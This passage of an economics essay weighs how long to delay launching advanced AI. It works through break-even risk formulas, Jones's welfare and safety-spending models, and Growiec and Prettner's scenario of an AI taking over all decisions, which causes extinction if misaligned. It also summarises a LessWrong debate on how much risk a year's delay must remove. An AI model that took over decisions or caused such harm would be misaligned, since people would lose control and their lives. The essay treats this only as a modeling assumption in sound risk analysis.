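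The answer depends mostly on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value and also appeared in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption is worth the same amount however rich they already are. Jones finds that large gains in consumption can then justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2 or more, welfare cannot rise above a fixed limit, and the acceptable risk is much smaller even if AI makes people infinitely rich.

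Suppose a year of life at today's standard of living is worth five times a year's consumption, which is close to what American safety regulators assume. If γ is 2, a year at today's consumption is worth 5 units of welfare and a year of infinite consumption is worth 6. Infinite wealth would then justify a risk of at most one in six, even if the alternative were no growth at all. If consumption would instead grow by 2% a year without AI, and people discount the future by 2% a year (half for impatience and half for the chance of dying), the limit falls to about 8%, because they would eventually have become rich anyway.

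If γ is 1, utility has no ceiling as consumption grows. Ten times today's consumption adds 2.3 units of utility a year, and a hundred times adds 4.6. Houlden (2024) points out in a summary of Jones's paper that infinite consumption would then justify any risk short of certain extinction.

A short delay loses only a small part of the total gain. In the example with γ at 2, postponing infinite wealth by a year loses at most 1 unit out of a lifetime total of 300, so avoiding that delay is worth no more than a third of a percentage point of extinction risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the break-even risk is about 3%. Lost income alone is a much weaker reason to hurry than Bostrom's death rate, which gave a break-even risk of 19%.

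Longer life changes the answer because each additional year adds a full 6 units of welfare. If AI also halves the death rate in the example, from 1% to 0.5% a year, lifetime welfare with AI rises from 300 units to 400, and the acceptable risk in a choice between launching and never launching rises from 8% to 31%. Jones finds a similar jump in his own model, where halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to 25% or more, as he explains in *What point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR. Unless γ is close to 1, then, the person-affecting case for haste depends largely on better medicine, and it would be much weaker if AI made people rich but left them ageing as they do now.

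### Paying for safety instead of waiting

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and considers how much people should pay to make it safer. American regulators value a life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 to an average American, which is more than a year's output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

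In his baseline case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that part. Under these assumptions, people who care only about themselves should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk were half as large, they should spend 8.3%. If they also gave weight to one future generation as large as the present population, the baseline figure would rise to 29.5%.

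None of these inputs is well known, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs, the best level was zero because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

The effectiveness of spending is a guess, much like the guesses about r, but the results bear on delay in two ways. Money that speeds up safety research can lower R without making anyone wait for new medicine. And a year of delay that removes a full percentage point of risk would be worth more than a year's GDP to Americans alive today, if they gained nothing from an earlier launch except income. It would take a very large loss of growth to outweigh that. (If the launch would also end most deaths from disease and old age, the deaths during the delay have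 to be subtracted, at the same price per life.)

### Growth after an AI takeover

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) model a world in which AI takes over all important decisions. If its goals match human interests, consumption grows by 5% to 40% a year, compared with 1.75% if humans stay in charge. If they don't, everyone dies at once. The acceptable probability of misalignment again depends mainly on γ.

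| Yearly growth with AI | Yearly discount rate | Acceptable risk, γ = 1 | Acceptable risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5.5% | 0.0005% |
| 10% | 1% | 40% | 0.0006% |
| 30% | 3% | 45% | 0.0012% |
| 40% | 0.2% | 91% | 0.0002% |

Patient people accept more risk when γ is 1, because they put more weight on the enormous consumption of later centuries. When γ is 2, people accept hardly any risk in any of the cases.

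Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that starts out well aligned but later causes extinction and can't be corrected. With growth of 10%, a discount rate of 1% and γ at 1, people would be indifferent between a world without such an AI and one that was certain to end 145 years after the takeover. With γ at 2, they would be indifferent only if the end came about 1,200 years after the takeover.

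The risks in the last column are tiny largely because the model values life so highly. Its results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life is barely worth living. At γ = 2, that makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, while Jones's figure of $10 million for a whole remaining life makes it worth four or five. With a value of life like his, the simple example above gave an acceptable risk of about 8% at the same γ. The problem is much smaller at γ = 1, where the model makes a year of life worth about eleven years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner have good reason to conclude that people should be far more cautious when γ is 2, but their model greatly exaggerates how much more.

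They also point out that the people who decide may not share the public's caution. The leaders of AI companies have succeeded in business by taking risks, and competition may push them to gamble even when they would prefer to wait.

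## Which parameter values favour haste

On the impersonal view, the break-even risk, R* = h/(h + r), depends only on the hazard rate (h) and the rate of safety progress (r). The table gives R* for twelve combinations of h and r. The figures in brackets show how long it is best to wait if AI carries a 20% risk today.

| State risk per year (h) | r = 1% | r = 5% | r = 10% | r = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
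| 0.01% | 1.0% (301 years) | 0.2% (92 years) | 0.1% (53 years) | 0.03% (21 years) |
| 0.1% | 9.1% (79 years) | 2.0% (46 years) | 1.0% (30 years) | 0.3% (14 years) |
| 1% | 50% (no wait) | 17% (4 years) | 9.1% (8 years) | 3.2% (6 years) |

Launching now is best if today's AI risk is below the break-even risk. A high state risk, a low present AI risk, or safety work that achieves little therefore favours haste. An immediate launch is best in only one of the twelve combinations at a 20% AI risk, in four at 5%, and in eight at just under 1%.

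Some rows are more plausible than others. Published estimates support a range for h of about 0.001% to 0.1% a year, so the middle row is at the top of that range and the bottom row is ten times higher. But h also includes the yearly chance of a permanent ban if the ban would be a total loss, so a state risk of 0.1% and a 0.9% chance of a ban add up to the bottom row's 1% a year.

R* depends only on the ratio of h to r, which is why 1.0% appears twice in the table. The length of the wait also depends on the speed of research. With h at 0.1% and r at 10%, risk falls from 20% to 1% in 30 years. With both rates ten times lower, the target is the same, but reaching it takes 300 years.

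### Why fast research lowers the bar but shortens the wait

R* is the level of risk at which another year of delay stops being worthwhile. It falls as safety research gets faster, because a year of fast research removes a lot of danger even when the risk is already low.

Faster research still shortens the wait, even though it lowers the target. In the middle row, raising r from 1% to 30% cuts the break-even risk by a factor of 27. Reaching that lower risk takes about five times as much proportional progress, but progress is thirty times as fast, so the wait falls from 79 years to 14.

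*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) finds the same structure in biology, economics and machine learning. Its general rule is to wait while a reward grows faster than the discount rate, and to act when the two rates are equal. Here the reward is the chance of a safe launch, 1 − R, and the discount rate is h. Since that chance can't exceed 100%, very fast research soon leaves it little room to grow.

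Very slow research also shortens the best wait, because waiting then reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. With h at 0.1% and a starting risk of 20%, launching immediately is best if r is below 0.4% a year. As r increases beyond that, the best wait rises to about 80 years when r is a little over 1%, then falls. Bostrom finds the same rise and fall when he counts the lives of people alive today, but with much shorter waits.

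A high state risk therefore does not justify haste on its own. In Gan's scenario, keeping the first model in use carries a hazard of nearly 3% a year, higher than in the bottom row of the table. But a year of safety research removes about 64% of all later hazard, so the break-even risk is still below 3%, far less than the scenario's starting risk of 75%.

### A low hazard and steady research

Suppose the superforecasters are roughly right about dangers other than AI, so that h is 0.01% a year. Suppose also that AI carries a 20% risk today and that research lowers this risk by 5% a year. The first year of delay then removes 1 percentage point of AI risk and adds 0.008 points of risk from other dangers, a ratio of 125 to 1.

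Research would reach the break-even risk of 0.2% after 92 years, by which time the chance of success would have risen from 80% to 98.9%. Most of that gain comes much earlier. The chance of success is 95.3% for a launch after 30 years and 97.9% after 50, so there is little reason to wait the full 92. On these figures, it is better to wait several decades.

This verdict is very robust to errors in h. If h were ten times higher, the best wait would still be 46 years. The verdict is much less robust to the political risk that the delay becomes permanent. If there were no other route to a good future, a 0.1% yearly chance of permanent delay would cut the best wait to 45 years, and a 1% chance would cut it to three and a half. When the hazard rate is this low, almost all the expected loss from a long delay comes from the chance that people lose control of it.

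### A high hazard and slow research

Now suppose h is 1% a year, perhaps because the tools for making pathogens have spread widely or the great powers are close to war. AI again carries a 20% risk, but safety research lowers it by only 1% a year. The first year of delay lowers total risk by 0.2 points by making AI safer, but raises it by 0.8 points through exposure to these other dangers.

On these assumptions, launching now is better than waiting, even with a horrifying 20% chance of catastrophe, because the break-even risk is 50%. Waiting ten years would lower the chance of success from 80% to 74%, and waiting fifty would lower it to 53%.

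But waiting would be better if AI risk were 60% instead of 20%, if a successful AI removed less than a quarter of the state risk, or if r were above 4% a year. People can do something about r. If research is slow because few people are working on it, rather than because the problem is hard, it would be a mistake to launch before trying to speed it up.

The hazard rate can also change. McAleese recommends reducing all sources of existential risk and promoting "differential technological development", which means advancing protective technologies before dangerous ones. He also suggests that enhancing human intelligence could lower AI risk. If such measures cut h from 1% to 0.2% in this example, the break-even risk would fall to 17%, and an immediate launch would no longer be best.

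### When the two moral views disagree

The impersonal and person-affecting views disagree when, for example, the hazard is a middling 0.1% a year, safety progress is 10% a year and AI risk is 5%. On the impersonal view, the first year of delay removes 0.5 points of AI risk and adds about 0.1 points of risk from the hazard. The break-even AI risk is 1%, and the best wait is 16 years, which raises humanity's chance of success from 95.0% to 97.4%.

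People alive today have much more to lose from delay. About 0.76% of them die each year, and the chance of an existential catastrophe raises the annual loss to 0.86%. Since 95% of the people lost would have lived through a safe launch, they lose about 0.8 points from a year's delay. They gain 0.5 points from the extra safety and another 0.07 from the ordinary life they live while waiting. The loss is larger than the combined gain, so the person-affecting view favours launching now. During a 16-year wait, about 12% of the people now alive, nearly a billion, would die of ordinary causes.

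More research could not settle this disagreement, because both sides accept the same facts. The first year of delay is a net loss of about 0.25 points for living people, but it adds 0.4 points to humanity's chance of survival. Waiting that year is therefore right for anyone who values all future generations together at more than about 60% of what living people would gain from a safe launch. Someone who gives future people equal weight as a group should wait, and even that is a low weight if future people are as numerous as they could be.

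The views can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose AI risk is 98% and research cannot lower it. In Bostrom's launch-or-never comparison, launching gives people a 2% chance of 1,400 more years. That averages 28 years, less than the 40 they have without launching, so they should never launch. The impersonal view favours launching, because a constant hazard rate otherwise makes extinction certain in the long run, and even a 2% chance of lasting safety is better than none.

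Ryan Greenblatt described this split in the comments on KatjaGrace's LessWrong post in May 2025. He guessed that, on a common-sense view focused on living people, AI should be delayed indefinitely if it would kill 5–20% of them and delay could not make it safer. Because he gives most weight to the long-term future, he would be unhappy with an indefinite delay even if the risk were unavoidably very high. His 5–20% is far below Bostrom's 97%, mainly because he thinks ordinary people are much more averse to risk than a sum of expected years reflects.

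Another commenter, J Bostock, asked whether a five-year pause would be worthwhile even if it only postponed an AI catastrophe by five years. Matthew Barnett replied that it would be if the threat were an asteroid, which has no benefits, but that postponing AI also postpones the medicine it might bring. Bostrom's formula supports Barnett in most cases. At the present death rate, a year's delay that brings no safety progress is good for people now alive only if AI risk is above about 91%.

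### Exchange rates for a year of delay

In the same discussion, several people stated how much existential risk a year of delay would have to remove to be worthwhile, and their answers differ by a factor of 500.

| Whose estimate | Reduction needed (percentage points) | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Logan Riggs | 1 | Deaths among people alive today, all weighted equally |
| Greenblatt, all considered | 0.1 | Deaths, plus the chance that outside shocks make the AI transition worse |
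| Oliver Habryka, for society | 0.01 | A year's benefits from AI, as a government would weigh them |
| Greenblatt, deaths alone | 0.002 | Deaths during the delay, set against humanity's whole future |

A commenter observed that some people would happily accept a 50% chance of death for a 50% chance of aligned superintelligence. Riggs replied that this gamble might suit someone who would otherwise die within a year, but most people can also wait. He reasoned that because about 1% of the world's population dies each year, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of doom by more than 1 percentage point. By this reasoning, anyone who puts the risk below 1% should not delay at all, though Riggs put it at about 10%.

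Riggs's figure is a little high. With the actual death rate, and allowing for the people who would have died in a failed launch anyway, a year's delay would have to cut his 10% risk by about 0.6 percentage points. He also noted that parents who care mostly about their young children should accept a year's delay for a cut of 0.1 points, or possibly even 0.02. When Michael Dickens objected that the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, Riggs agreed that including them would drastically lower the figure. Barnett defended leaving them out, at least partly because people who might never exist have a less clear moral claim than people who already do.

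Greenblatt's lower figure includes ordinary deaths. About 0.7% of the population dies each year, and he would accept a year of those deaths to avoid 0.002 percentage points of existential risk. So he treats one percentage point of existential risk as about 350 times as bad as the ordinary deaths of 1% of the population.

His 0.1 is fifty times higher, but he cares no more about those deaths. The figure applies when at least the United States is already acting strongly against misalignment and has delayed AI by many years. He puts the chance of a shock that could end this careful regime at about 1% a year. If, for illustration, such a shock raised the danger from AI by 10 percentage points, another year of delay would add an expected 0.1 points of risk. This is the same kind of risk as a careless rival launching first, so it would be wrong to add his 0.1 to a separate estimate of that risk.

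Habryka, who runs LessWrong, first took the 0.1% to be the extinction risk worth accepting to get AI's benefits a year earlier. He called it very aggressive and said he would be extremely surprised if any government knowingly accepted that trade. Once Greenblatt explained the shocks, Habryka agreed that the figure made sense. Greenblatt accepted that governments would refuse the explicit trade, but said that with nuclear weapons they seem to live with huge risks that they could reduce by making some sacrifices. He suspected that people might refuse both to add 0.1% of risk to speed AI up by a year and to slow it down by a year to remove the same risk.

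These differences matter only if the benefit of a delay falls between the stated rates. Greenblatt's well-timed two-year pause would remove 5 to 7.5 points of takeover risk a year, enough for everyone in the table to accept it. If a pause removed only 0.2 points, Riggs would reject it and the others would accept it. Barnett expects a pause to reduce risk so little that the choice of exchange rate could well determine whether he would accept one.

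### What spending reveals

Barnett thinks the common-sense rate is closer to 1 point than to 0.1, based on how people behave. Societies spend far more on healthcare and medical research than on preventing human extinction, and existential risk gets almost no political attention. He adds that if people cared greatly about the distant future, the US government would probably have less debt, national savings would be higher, and birth rates would not have fallen so sharply.

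Greenblatt replied that the same method would show that people hardly mind dying of old age, since research on ageing gets even less money than work on catastrophic risks, and many people don't take steps that would lengthen their lives considerably. He said he had meant that most people want their children to grow up and live normal lives, not that they care about the next million years. To get a figure from revealed preferences alone, he started from a little below the death rate of Americans in their thirties, 0.25% a year, and halved it to allow for the priority people give to children, which again gives roughly 0.1 points.

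Barnett answered that much ordinary medicine targets the diseases of old age, even if nobody calls it anti-ageing research. Anti-smoking campaigns, for example, slow the build-up of lung damage. He predicted that people would eagerly pay for treatments proven to slow ageing. Greenblatt mostly accepted this and moved somewhat towards Barnett's view, but he guessed that people would still say the death of a child or younger adult matters 5 to 10 times as much as whether someone lives to 130. He added that societies spend heavily to preserve their governments, which suggests that they would object to an AI taking power even if it killed nobody.

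Barnett is right that people put a high value on the lives of the old, but spending is weak evidence about the exchange rate because it depends on what people believe as well as what they value. Someone who has never taken extinction seriously, or who thinks money could do nothing about it, will spend nothing on preventing it however much he cares about his grandchildren. More generally, Tannira and Bettencourt point out that a reward that grows slowly produces the same behaviour as a high discount rate. They also report that measured discount rates poorly predict what people do outside the laboratory.

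### What uncertainty about the hazard does

So far h has been a known number. If it is instead equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% a year, its average is 0.505%, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% case, in which the world is dangerous.

That average falls as time passes without a catastrophe. If 10,000 worlds start out half safe and half dangerous, about 4,950 of the safe ones and 1,840 of the dangerous ones remain after a century. Only 27% of the surviving worlds are then dangerous, so their average hazard is 0.28%. The average falls because dangerous worlds disappear faster, not because any world has become safer. People who are still alive therefore have some reason to think their world was safe all along.

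The biologist Peter Sozou worked out a smoother version in 1998, which *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) applies to machine learning. If the possible hazard rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the expected chance of surviving t years is 1/(1 + kt), and the average hazard among survivors is k/(1 + kt). If k is 0.5% a year, the average hazard falls from 0.5% to 0.33% a year after a century.

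The effect is tiny for a short pause, since the average in the two-valued example falls only from 0.505% to 0.48% in ten years. It also matters little when research is fast. With r at 10% and a starting AI risk of 20%, the best wait is 15 years, compared with 14 if the average stayed at today's value. But with r at 1% and a starting risk of 40%, the best wait is 27 years, compared with 18 under a constant average.

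Finding out whether the world is safe or dangerous would help more. In the example with fast research, the best wait is 53 years in the safe world and 8 in the dangerous one, so waiting 15 years suits neither. Choosing the date without knowing which world it is gives an 88.8% chance of success. Knowing the true hazard from the start would raise that to 91.7%, a larger gain than the first year of safety research provides. Better evidence about how easily people can make dangerous pathogens would therefore be valuable even if it never reduced the danger.

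Uncertainty about r also increases the loss to AI customers. If safety research might be only 69% as productive as Gan's scenario assumes, customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service under the regulator's plan for limiting both danger and delay. If the regulator were sure that research would be as productive as assumed, they would lose 4.1% under the plan of the same type that minimises their loss.

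### Keeping the option to launch

A developer who waits can still launch next year, but a launch can't be undone. This is a good reason for caution, but the break-even rule already includes most of it. In the running example, being able to wait for the best date raises the chance of success from 90% to 96.7%. Someone who works out the best date and then adds a further allowance for irreversibility counts the same advantage twice.

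Safety tests can add value beyond those 6.7 points, but only if decision-makers are willing and able to change their plans in response to the results, as Bostrom stresses.

The option can also expire. A government may ban AI permanently, a rival may launch first, and for anyone now alive the option ends at death. The versions of the rule that include a chance of permanent relinquishment, a careless rival or a personal death rate already account for these losses. An argument from irreversibility has no force against counting these losses, because they are irreversible too.

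### Actors who fear for their own survival

The decision may fall to someone whose hazard rate is higher than humanity's. Binder's example is a government threatened by nuclear war. Humanity would probably survive such a war, but the government might not, so even in fairly peaceful times its hazard rate may be closer to 1% a year than 0.1%. With safety progress of 10% a year, the government would rationally launch AI once the risk from AI fell to 9%, whereas the best threshold for humanity is 1%.

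If the starting risk is 20%, this government would wait 8 years instead of 30. If the true hazard to humanity is 0.1% a year, that choice lowers humanity's chance of success from 96% to 90%, even if the government has misjudged nothing. The same reasoning could apply to a company with a 10% yearly chance of going bankrupt. If its managers cared only about the company's survival, they would launch at a 50% risk, but presumably few people value their own lives so little.

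KatjaGrace argues that AI risk puts most people on the same side, because winning the contest to control AI is worth nothing if the AI then ends humanity. She thinks the two camps mainly disagree about how dangerous AI is. That is surely part of the dispute, but Binder's example shows that two governments with identical estimates of AI risk could still choose launch dates decades apart if one of them expected to be destroyed in the meantime.

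The government would launch early if it feared for its survival or if it thought more safety research would achieve nothing, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which was the reason. Better evidence about safety research would help only if the government doubted the value of that research. If it feared for its survival, other countries would have to make it feel safer. A credible security guarantee that lowered its own hazard from 1% to 0.3% a year would lower the AI risk it was willing to accept from 9% to about 3% and lengthen its wait from 8 years to 19.
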